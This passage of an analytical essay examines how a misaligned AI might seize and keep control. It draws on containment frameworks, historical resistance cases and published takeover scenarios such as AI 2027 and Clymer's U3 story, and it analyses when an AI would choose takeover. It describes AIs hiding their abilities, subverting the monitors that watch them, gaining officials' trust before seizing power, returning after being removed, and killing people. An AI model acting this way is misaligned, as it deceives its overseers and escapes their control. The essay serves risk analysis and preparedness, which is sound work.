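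Vermeer chose not to cover local measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres, and says they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when people know which sites to target. He concludes that the global options are unlikely to be reliable. Countries should therefore plan a coordinated response and make preventing the emergency their priority. All three options also need a working government to order them, so they are more useful for stopping a seizure than for undoing one.

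### Containing an AI and then removing it

Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, has since tried to put such measures in order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. People need a response plan for the first kind, but for the second they can only prepare in advance, so that regaining control would be very costly rather than impossible.

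He then separates hostile AI systems from accidents, such as many systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast, because the trouble should end once the systems are disconnected. A hostile AI will adapt, so officials would take increasingly severe steps against it and keep each one in place until they had confirmed the danger was over. He groups the measures into three classes.

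| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it compute, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on compute |
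| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries, disconnecting shared infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that a measure is justified when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure would. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care, so he reserves them for cases where humanity is about to be completely disempowered. The rule is hard to apply to a hostile AI that does little damage until it is ready. By the time the harm justified cutting off electricity, the AI might have its own supply.

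After containing the AI, people would also have to keep it from coming back. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's phones and home computers, along with a small program that watches the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions are relaxed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents returned within days of an eviction without anything so elaborate. Gruetzemacher thinks the only certain remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers. People would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything if the AI stayed quiet.

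The framework's most useful proposals concern preparation. Robots could need regular permission from equipment that people control, enforced in hardware so that software could not override it. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network. Stores of food and medicine would make a blackout less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one, which might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't covered how to detect an incident or coordinate between countries. RAND's players considered this coordination vital against a rogue AI and wanted plans for arranging it quickly.

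### Acting locally

If orders from the centre stopped arriving, or nobody could trust them, people would have to manage with whatever was nearby. In December 2015 hackers took over the control computers of three electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand, and restored the supply within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

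Local action of this kind needs manual controls and people who know how to use them, and companies tend to give up both when they automate. It can also fail for lack of coordination. A crew that reconnects a power line may not know that the line also feeds a data centre the next town is trying to shut down. Even a town that keeps its own water running cannot make its own insulin, so an AI might not have to defeat such efforts directly if it could wait for supplies to run out.

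People could do more with equipment that the AI does not control, such as old lorries, diesel generators, paper maps and computers that have never gone online. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, partly because officers worried that an enemy might disrupt satellite signals. But lorries need fuel and generators need parts, and the companies that supply them organise deliveries over the networks. An army with thousands of older vehicles might fight for several weeks before it had to capture a refinery to get more fuel.

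### Egypt without the internet

Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, the Egyptian government shut down the internet and mobile phone service across most of the country. Until then the protests in Cairo had mostly stayed in and around Tahrir Square. That day they spread across the city, and by six in the evening the police had lost control and the government had called in the army. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

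The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that the shutdown helped the protesters. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) treats it as a natural experiment and compares where people gathered before and after the government cut communications. Slee (2011), a technology writer who commented on an early version of the study, notes that one large gathering became eight protests. In IranWire's interview *Social Media, The Dictator's Friend or Foe?*, Hassanpour describes how this might have happened. People who had ignored the protests noticed that their phones were dead, and others went outside to find out what was going on. Without a central source of news, they gathered near home, so the police had to be in many places at once.

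Hassanpour supports this with a model in which a few people will protest whatever happens and the rest join once enough of the people they can see are protesting. Suppose a man joins when a fifth of the people he can see are protesting. Online he follows 1,000 people, of whom 100 are protesting, so he stays at home. After the shutdown he sees only 20 neighbours. If five of them are protesting, he joins. In a street with only one protester, he would still stay at home. Cutting people off can therefore produce many separate protests even though fewer people know what is happening in the country as a whole.

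The timing weakens the Egyptian evidence. January 28 was a Friday, when millions of Egyptians go to midday prayers, and organisers had already called for large demonstrations afterwards. The mosques would have given people many places to gather even if their phones had worked. But Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, also argues that the blackout mobilised people, and that social media had supplemented conversation in the street rather than replaced it. Keating's *How censorship can backfire* draws a comparison with Iran, where the largest demonstrations of the 1979 revolution took place during an information blackout.

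Iran is also a counterexample. In November 2019, its government cut off nearly all internet access for about a week while security forces killed more than 300 protesters, and the protests ended. Egypt's police ran out of men and its army did not fire on the crowds, whereas Iran had enough men, and they were willing to shoot. A blackout seems to hurt a ruler most when he has too few enforcers to cover a whole city or cannot rely on them.

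### Iraq with mobile phones

An AI could also leave the networks on and listen. The best evidence about this comes from Iraq, where companies built a mobile phone system during the insurgency. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, combined records of the phone network from 2004 to 2009 with data on attacks. They checked whether violence changed in districts where coverage improved, and then whether it changed around each new tower after the tower began working. In the tower analysis, they compared towers that brought a place its first coverage with towers that only added capacity to existing coverage.

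Attacks fell in districts where phone coverage improved. Around towers that brought substantial new coverage, violence fell by about 40 per cent of its average level, but there was no such drop around towers that only added capacity. This is surprising because insurgents used phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs. They had spared the phone network while attacking water and electricity, and had threatened companies for building it too slowly.

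Shapiro and Weidmann suggest two explanations. Residents could report insurgents by phone without anyone seeing them talk to soldiers, and the Americans could intercept calls and track phones. The data cannot show how much each contributed, because the relevant intelligence is secret. The effect may be the opposite elsewhere. In a study of Africa that they discuss, new coverage raised the chance of a recorded armed clash in an area the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Many African governments may be unable to use the information phones supply, or people may simply report more violence once they have phones. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* therefore advises some governments to spread mobile coverage and others to restrict it.

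An AI might receive few tips. Iraqis who called the soldiers often feared the insurgents more than the soldiers, and people under an AI might have nobody worse to fear. But the AI could still intercept messages. The Egyptian and Iraqi results suggest that an AI short of enforcers would do better to keep the phones working. A shutdown would send people into the streets and cut off the messages that would help it find the organisers before a crowd formed.

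People who understood this would have to stay off the network. They could meet in person, print leaflets, send couriers or use amateur radio. They would need to know and trust one another beforehand, because a stranger's message might come from the AI. They would also have to accept delays of days. Osama bin Laden lived for more than five years in a house in Pakistan with no telephone or internet. American intelligence found him by tracing his courier, partly through the courier's phone. Couriers can keep a small group operating for a long time, but one careless courier can expose it, and an AI with access to street cameras could follow many of them.

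### When a ruler can do without people

Sharp's theory explains why resistance can work but not how often it does. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or gain independence. By their count, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted far more people, including the old, the cautious and parents. This gave the campaigns more links to the soldiers, officials and business owners whose support the ruler needed, and who were more likely to change sides when they were not under attack.

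Chenoweth later observed that none of these campaigns had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at the peak. Worldwide, that would be about 280 million people. Chenoweth has stressed that the figure describes past campaigns and is no guarantee for future ones. Campaigns may also attract large crowds partly because they already look likely to win. By Chenoweth's later count, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, partly because governments have become better at dealing with them.

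Bahrain is an especially relevant exception to the 3.5 per cent rule. In February 2011 more than 100,000 people demonstrated there, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens, but the monarchy survived. Its revenue came largely from oil, which took few workers to produce, so it needed little from the protesters. It had also recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and in March Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support it, so the protesters had few relatives among the forces they faced.

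An AI with machines to do its work and guard its sites would be in a stronger position than the king of Bahrain. Sharp's six sources of power would no longer depend on people, so the AI would not need anyone to accept its authority, and a strike would not hurt it. Chenoweth and Stephan's mechanism would fail for the same reason. A crowd can shame a conscript who sees a relative in it, but not a guard robot, and there might be no officials or business owners left whose defection would matter.

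Most people would probably lose the power to harm an AI by striking well before it became self-sufficient. Suppose it still needed ten thousand technicians and nobody else. The technicians could badly harm it by stopping work, so it would have good reason to treat them well or watch them closely. Guarding them would take only 200 people, even at the ratio of 20 per 1,000 often quoted for counterinsurgency. If everyone else in the world went on strike, the AI would lose only what the technicians needed to live on.

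People could still sabotage an AI's equipment after it stopped needing their labour, as long as some of that equipment, such as a power line, was exposed. This could reverse Chenoweth and Stephan's advice to resist nonviolently. Nonviolence has done better partly because it wins over people the ruler depends on. Once an AI depended on no one, only damage would put pressure on it, and small groups with technical knowledge would matter more than crowds. Their attacks would also give the AI a reason to treat everyone as a threat, including people who had taken no part.

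## Whether stories of fast takeover merge the two phases

Many people get their picture of an AI takeover from stories, and the best-known ones are about fast takeovers. Like popular accounts of the conquest of Mexico that end in August 1521, these stories may describe how an AI seizes the capital as if that also pacified the country.

Writers have dealt with the second phase in four ways. Some end the story once the AI has won, without explaining why. Some argue that a single act would accomplish both phases. Some have the AI kill people instead of governing them, and some have it gain people's obedience beforehand, while they still trust it. The complaint that these stories merge the two phases is fair only where the writer gives no argument for merging them.

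### Stories that end at victory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an influential early scenario. In the "covert preparation phase", an AI far more capable than people hides its abilities and plans, and gets what it needs through hacking, persuasion and money. The "overt implementation phase" begins when the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. This phase might start with a strike that kills everyone, using a weapon the AI has already designed and put in place. If the AI was sure that people couldn't interfere, it might not bother to attack them, but they would die anyway as it covered the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing plants.

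Bostrom's two phases divide the story at the point where the AI stops needing secrecy, so the seizure and the pacification both fall in the overt phase. The strike can complete them together because he assumes that the AI has learned to build factories from tiny machines that copy themselves, and could cover the planet with its own industry in perhaps days or weeks. Such an AI would have no period of depending on humans. Without those factories, the strike would kill people the AI still needed for maintenance.

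Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without assuming superintelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), published on his blog, Cold Takes, assumes AI that is only about as capable as a remote worker. It also assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

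Karnofsky expects such AIs to behave well until they can win, just as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government. They would also need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build factories and weapons. They might get it by recruiting people to rent it for them, or by using a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. Eventually people would hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries. These AIs would found a second capital rather than capture the existing one, and build up strength there until they could defeat everyone else.

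The essay stops at that point. Karnofsky defines defeat as an outcome in which "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", but each of these would involve a different second phase. The AIs would need overseers if they enslaved people, and guards if they held eight billion captives. Killing everyone would require neither, but would leave hundreds of millions of AIs dependent on whatever robots they had. Karnofsky doesn't choose among the three. He wanted to persuade people who found the idea of a war with AI comical that the AIs could win it, and he didn't need to describe the aftermath to do that. But the aftermath would be hardest for AIs with roughly human abilities.

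Karnofsky compared AIs with rebels, warning that people in civil wars start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity. One reader replied that this would apply to humans too, and that humans would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war, because nearly all of them would lose from an AI takeover. The reader didn't think their own objection was strong, given humanity's record on global problems.

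### Killing most people and guarding the rest

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, imagined a much bloodier takeover in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). He set most of the story in 2026, but he called it his worst nightmare and said he didn't expect progress to be so fast.

In Clymer's story, a company called OpenEye trains U3, an AI that develops aims of its own and hides them. In March 2026, U3 secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres. It passes a copy of itself to Israeli intelligence, is soon running in China and Russia too, and builds up a hidden supply of chips. Clymer writes that "humanity has already lost" at this point, though nobody has died yet.

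The details of his story make this doubtful. U3 estimates that people could clean OpenEye's machines in about six months if they discovered the intrusion. It also expects to have trouble spreading further if they learn it has betrayed them, so it prepares evidence to blame a hacker. Its victory therefore depends on nobody finding out, or on OpenEye being unwilling to spend six months on repairs while competitors catch up.

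Clymer then interrupts the story to say that he had trouble writing the rest. He was 22 and hadn't studied biology seriously since school, and he felt the ending was already clear because U3 was like a chess grandmaster with an extra queen. But he found it unsatisfying to rely on a "superintelligence of the gaps", so he tried to work out what U3 would have to do.

U3 has to do a great deal to take over. It plants false intelligence to bring the United States and China to the edge of war, then starts the war by imitating a commander's voice and supplying the correct codes. Two weeks later it releases an engineered pandemic. (The story's dates are inconsistent, since the war begins in July and the pandemic in June.) It offers governments vaccines and food in exchange for surrender. Russia accepts, and U3's soldiers fasten an explosive around the president's neck, a crude form of indirect rule.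 The Americans and Chinese ignore the offer and bomb U3's bases, many of which are decoys. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity is alive.

The deaths leave few people who could resist, but U3 still needs workers. It vaccinated criminal gangs and cults in advance or sent them protective suits, and it now puts them to work in its factories. Cameras and microphones record everything they do, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears. U3's soldiers collect starving survivors from their attics and tell them that other AIs would have been worse. By 2031 robots outnumber human workers and U3 can do without people. It keeps the survivors in glass domes because it has a "grain of morality" left and keeping them takes few resources.

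Clymer gives U3 a second phase of more than four years because U3 depends on people. But he covers the recovery of industry, from early 2027 to 2031, in four sentences. One reader commented that so few people could never keep the necessary industries running. The number of survivors might be enough, since three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, and Cotra and Lee guess that AI now depends on tens of millions. But most of them would lack the right skills. If survival were random, only about 2,400 of TSMC's employees would be alive, hungry and scattered across Taiwan and elsewhere, so U3 might have done better to vaccinate engineers.

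### Winning obedience first

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the violence comes last. In the ending where the United States keeps racing China, a committee of officials and executives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It could plausibly stage a coup by then, but people could probably still unplug it. It decides to gain their trust instead. Looking back, the narrator calls December "probably the last month" in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

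Agent-5 doesn't seize anything that month. People still staff the power stations and the army, and officials had agreed earlier in the year to set up an emergency shutdown system for the data centres. Until well into 2028, a strike by a few thousand electricians could probably have stopped Agent-5. The date depends on a judgement that nobody would call such a strike, because by then officials rely largely on Agent-5's advice to understand what is happening, and Agent-5 has subverted the systems that monitor it.

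Kokotajlo and colleagues support that judgement by describing how well things seem to go. New medicines arrive every week, governments are generous to people who lose their jobs, and campaigners for AI safety look foolish because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The story is weaker on the rest of the world, which watches the American and Chinese arms build-up "in horror" but does nothing that changes the outcome.

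Throughout 2028, people build the AI's factories for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In Rodriguez's interview, Kokotajlo compares such a worker to a "moist robot" and expects AIs to hire millions of people this way before they have enough machines. In the scenario, most people have no useful work by late 2029 and live on a luxurious basic income.

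The killing comes in mid-2030. Consensus-1, an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together, has filled its own zones with factories and begun building around people. Because they are in its way, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. According to the short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only once it has enough robots. Consensus-1 wants the land, as the colonists in Tasmania did, but the people it removes have already stopped resisting. Afterwards it keeps some human-like creatures, about as close to humans as corgis are to wolves, in imitation offices where they approve of everything they see.

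In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and takes great care not to be noticed. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on its video version of the story, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but chooses not to because the proof would attract attention.

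Sable's main weapon is an engineered plague. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of humanity is dead after six months. People use the AI to search for cures, and the shortage of workers ends their resistance to automation. Companies then build androids. The plague kills about 800 million people, but the deaths serve a different purpose from those in Clymer's story, where U3 kills until few people are left to resist it. Sable leaves nine in ten people alive and still working, with a new reason to want machines that can do their jobs.

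The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario also try to make governments depend on them. Agent-4 helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, and some governments respond by bringing it into their policing and cyberdefence. Many of its host countries also let it aim their drones and missiles. But the AIs settle for a deal. To enforce the resulting treaty, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute for several months and accept surveillance that is "stifling, but bearable". The AIs keep to the deal, so strictly speaking the story doesn't end in a takeover.

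The table compares the six.

| Story | When people lose any chance of recovering control | What people do afterwards | Who keeps power and factories running | For how long | What takes the place of pacification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | When the AI no longer needs secrecy | Die | Self-copying machines | The AI never depends on people | One strike, or nothing if people are harmless |
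| Karnofsky | When AIs with a secure headquarters can outfight everyone else | Die, serve or live in captivity | Human allies and robots | He gives no figure | He names three outcomes but no method |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Around December 2027, as officials come to rely on Agent-5 | Build factories, live on a basic income, die in 2030 | People under AI direction, then robots | Up to about two years | Trust and prosperity, long before the killing |
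| Clymer | Early 2026, when U3 controls OpenEye's data centres | Fight, hide and starve; some work under guard | Recruits and survivors, then robots | Until 2031 | Killing 97 per cent and watching the rest |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | After Sable's escape, with no single date | Look for cures and accept automation | People, then androids | At least six months | A plague that makes people depend on AI |
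| AI Futures Project | Never, because the AIs settle for a deal | Enforce a treaty | People, with robots in daily life from 2029 | Throughout the crisis | A treaty, with a fourth AI to enforce it |

### Where the complaint is fair

Karnofsky's essay is the clearest case of merging the two phases. He shows how AIs might come to outfight humanity and assumes that pacification would follow. Bostrom merges the phases on purpose, and whether he is right depends on whether his self-copying factories would work as he describes.

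The complaint doesn't fit the stories of 2025 as a whole. *AI 2027* puts about two and a half years between the loss of control and the killing, and explains what people do during that time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable keeps most people alive because it needs them. Clymer merges the phases when he writes that humanity has already lost, but he then spends half the story describing what U3 still has to do.

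In the most abrupt conquest in any of these stories, people take over with the help of an AI that is loyal to them. In a single sentence near the end of the AI Futures Project scenario, China's government and other authoritarian regimes fall and countries join a world government led by the United States. Some of China's about 1.4 billion people might welcome the change, but the Americans also expected a welcome in Baghdad in 2003, and an insurgency followed.

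A milder problem with nearly all the stories is that they describe the seizure month by month and then cover the following years only briefly, as Kokotajlo did in his essay on the conquistadors. This makes it easy to overlook how much they depend on robots replacing people quickly. If Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away, Agent-5 would have to keep the public's trust through a dozen presidential elections and at least one serious recession, and U3 would have to guard its workers until their grandchildren replaced them.

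### Whether a large enough lead makes the distinction idle

Someone who expects a fast takeover can reply that an AI far enough ahead would deal with the second phase as easily as the first, so a story that left out the second phase would be missing only detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position. They say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story of Sable isn't a prediction, and that any particular path becomes unlikely after a few choices, even if each is plausible. They think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because "many paths lead to the same destination". Another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that a faster story would have felt less plausible to readers, although real technologies sometimes arrive without warning. Sable's rise is therefore slow partly to make the story believable, and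 they wouldn't be surprised by a takeover with hardly any second phase.

A Lawfare critique of the book argues that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. It lists two other open questions on which their case depends: how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

The defence is sound for an AI that is ahead in everything. Bostrom's AI can build its own industry in weeks, so it makes no practical difference whether we call its strike a seizure or a pacification. But an AI could be far ahead in some respects and still need people. It might be so good at hacking that no government could keep it out, and still need somebody to replace a burnt-out transformer. U3 thinks hundreds of times faster than human experts, yet it has to wait days for laboratory experiments and years for its robots.

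The defence also concerns only who wins. In Clymer's story some people live out their lives in domes, while in *AI 2027* everyone dies. The AIs in both stories have an overwhelming lead by the end, so the size of the lead doesn't explain the difference. Clymer gives U3 a slight concern for people, and *AI 2027* gives its AIs almost none.

### How large the lead would have to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's framework for when an AI would choose to attempt a takeover helps to show what the defence assumes. His first conditions are that the AI can make plans and carry them out, and that it cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be worth the trouble. An AI that wanted only to fetch coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from ruling the world next year.

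An AI that met these conditions would then weigh five things:

- how much it would like the world after a successful takeover
- how much it would dislike what it had to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it was to succeed
- how bad failure would be for it
- how satisfied it would be with the best outcome it could get peacefully

The AI in the classic arguments has many easy routes to power, so most of this list hardly matters to it. It has little reason to fear failure, and if it refuses to use one method, it can find another. If success were less certain or the routes were few, it would have to consider everything on the list.

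Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, failure at 0 and its best peaceful alternative at 50. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failure would be much worse for it, say −100, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. But an AI that was 99.9 per cent sure of success, and valued failure at 0, would try even if the peaceful alternative was worth 99.

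Carlsmith doesn't discuss the two phases of conquest, but both phases affect an AI's chance of success, because a takeover fails if the AI seizes control and then loses it. Suppose one AI has a 90 per cent chance of seizing control, and then a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown in each year that it depends on people. A far stronger AI might have a 99.9 per cent chance of seizing control and a 0.1 per cent chance of being overthrown in each of those years.

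| Years of dependence after the seizure | Chance of lasting success, weaker AI | Chance of lasting success, stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 53% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 31% | 98.9% |
| 45 | under 1% | 95.5% |

For the stronger AI, the second phase makes little difference even if it lasts as long as Lee's forecast implies. If the weaker AI values a peaceful alternative at 50 and failure at 0, it should strike when it expects to depend on people for five years, but not when it expects to depend on them for ten. In reality, the yearly risk would probably fall as the AI tightened its control, so the weaker AI's chances over long periods are probably better than the table shows.

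The defence therefore assumes both that the seizure succeeds and that in any given year people would have almost no chance of undoing it, even while the AI still needed their work. That may be true of some future AI, but we can't infer it from the AI's skill at breaking into computers.

This also suggests when an AI would put obedience first. If seizing control now wouldn't change how long it takes to become self-sufficient, the AI should wait whenever a year of serving people is less dangerous than a year of ruling them. Agent-5 is in that position, because officials like it and give it more power every month, whereas a coup might get it unplugged. For U3, waiting is more dangerous, because rival AIs are growing stronger and some are telling people that it is misaligned. Clymer writes that U3's plan is more violent than it would have liked. In Carlsmith's terms, U3 has some inhibition against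 killing but sees no gentler route that is fast enough. The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project scenario have the easiest choice, because they value a one-in-ten chance of winning much less than the deal.

The argument that an AI could take over by many routes is also weaker if we count only routes that reach the end of the second phase. An AI might have hundreds of ways to enter a data centre, but until it has enough robots, all of them depend on getting people to keep the electricity on. Carlsmith notes that routes are easier to block when an AI has only a few, and people who controlled the power supply or the robot factories could block many at once. The AI could still pay, threaten or deceive them. It could also stay useful until they had built the robots for it, which would be the hardest route to block because it would look like good service until the end.

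## Gradual takeover, where entrenchment comes first

In a gradual takeover, the two phases of conquest can happen in reverse order. People first come to rely on AI systems and get used to acting on their advice, as the officials in *AI 2027* do with Agent-5. If the systems later seize control, they meet little resistance, and they may never have to seize it. The condition that matters is entrenchment, which means that removing AI systems would do a society more harm than it can or will bear.

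### The company that collected the emperor's taxes

The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, gained part of its power in India in this way, though it started with a battle. In June 1757 Robert Clive, with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey. The nawab had perhaps 50,000 men, but one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and took large payments from him. His successor, Mir Qasim, tried to rule independently, and the Company defeated him. In October 1764 it beat him again at Buxar, along with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the forces of the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II.

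In August 1765 the emperor, Shah Alam, granted the Company the Diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where some 20 million people lived. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. On paper, the emperor was still sovereign, the nawab was still responsible for police and criminal justice, and Indian officials still collected the taxes. But the Company now had the money that paid for armies, and the nawab lived on an allowance from the Company. In the early 1770s the Company stopped paying the emperor, though it went on minting coins in his name until 1835, nearly thirty years after his death.

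Other rulers came to depend on the Company by treaty. In 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad agreed to dismiss his French-trained troops and pay for Company battalions to protect him instead. He then no longer had an army that could remove those battalions. The arrangement suited the Company's usual method of indirect rule, and it is a good example of entrenchment because the Nizam was paying for a useful service that he could no longer cancel.

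After the revolt of 1857, the British government transferred rule of India from the East India Company to the Crown in 1858. The tax system and most of the officials stayed. Similarly, nationalising an AI company might change who gives the AI its orders without making anyone less dependent on the AI.

The parallel fits best in the decades after 1765, when the Company gained power by holding an office under a sovereign who could no longer dismiss it. It fits badly at the start, because Shah Alam granted the Diwani ten months after losing at Buxar, so in Bengal the seizure came before the dependence. The Company's history shows how a seizure can come to look like ordinary administration, but it is no precedent for a takeover without violence, since the Company went on to fight four wars against Mysore, three against the Marathas and two against the Sikhs. The Company also always depended on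 Indian soldiers, as the revolt showed.

### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose control to AI without a sudden coup. In the first half of his story, which he calls "going out with a whimper", no AI seeks power. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, so institutions pursue those instead of what people care about. A police force, for example, can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, which pursues measurable goals of its own. Some states may try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

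In the second half, some AI systems do seek influence. They gain it by being useful and looking harmless, since good behaviour in training gets them into positions of trust. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

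Christiano also describes a version without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same automated institutions. In this version the seizure comes last and takes almost no time, because AI systems already do the work of the army and the ministries. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared the systems to 100 billion employees. Once people had delegated that much, he said, they would have no alternative workforce, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

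In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a broader distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which together weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. By then a modest shock may be enough, so preventing that one might only delay the collapse.

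Accumulative risk need not lead to a takeover, since a collapse would also harm an AI that still depended on people. Entrenchment is a different danger because power stations, companies and ministries keep working, but people can no longer change the goals these serve.

### How three safeguards could fail together

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever sought power. They think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. That need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. The paper examines what would happen to the economy, culture and the state if it disappeared.

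In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that didn't. Employers and students would stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to replace, so fewer people could take the work back later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier step, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win even though their work no longer reflects what their human members value, the economy begins to drift from human values before any AI works alone.

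The harm that culture can do is limited at present, because ideas need people to spread them and a movement that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas without human help, so an ideology could harm people far more and still survive. Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney, the volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that machines can reproduce.

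States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a state collects 100 in taxes, of which 80 depends on people going to work. A general strike would threaten most of its revenue. If automation later reduced that 80 to 10, with the other 90 coming from AI companies, the state could ignore such a strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, as Bahrain's monarchy largely did when it survived the protests of 2011. AI could also replace the state's police and soldiers.

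Using one of these systems to correct another makes people rely more on a system that is also weakening. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could live without wages, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If it restricted harmful AI-made culture, it would gain more control over what citizens heard. Giving voters more power would help less if AI-made culture had shaped their opinions. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a February 2025 reply to critics, describes a shell game in which a specialist in one field assumes that another field will keep people in power.

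Such a future would not necessarily be an AI takeover, since every system might be doing what its developers intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, from disenfranchisement, where they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to disenfranchisement. Misaligned systems could then turn disenfranchisement into domination with very little effort, because the people they had to overcome would already have lost their jobs in the army, the ministries and the power stations.

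### Who would still be in charge

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The industrial explosion*, questioned the theory in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls rough notes. He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will own the AI. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, people can tax it. The result would be extreme inequality, with a few people very powerful and most powerless. Davidson doesn't see how those few would lose control if their AI was aligned, since truthful advisers would warn them and a few leaders could agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also expects a gradual problem to leave more time for a response.

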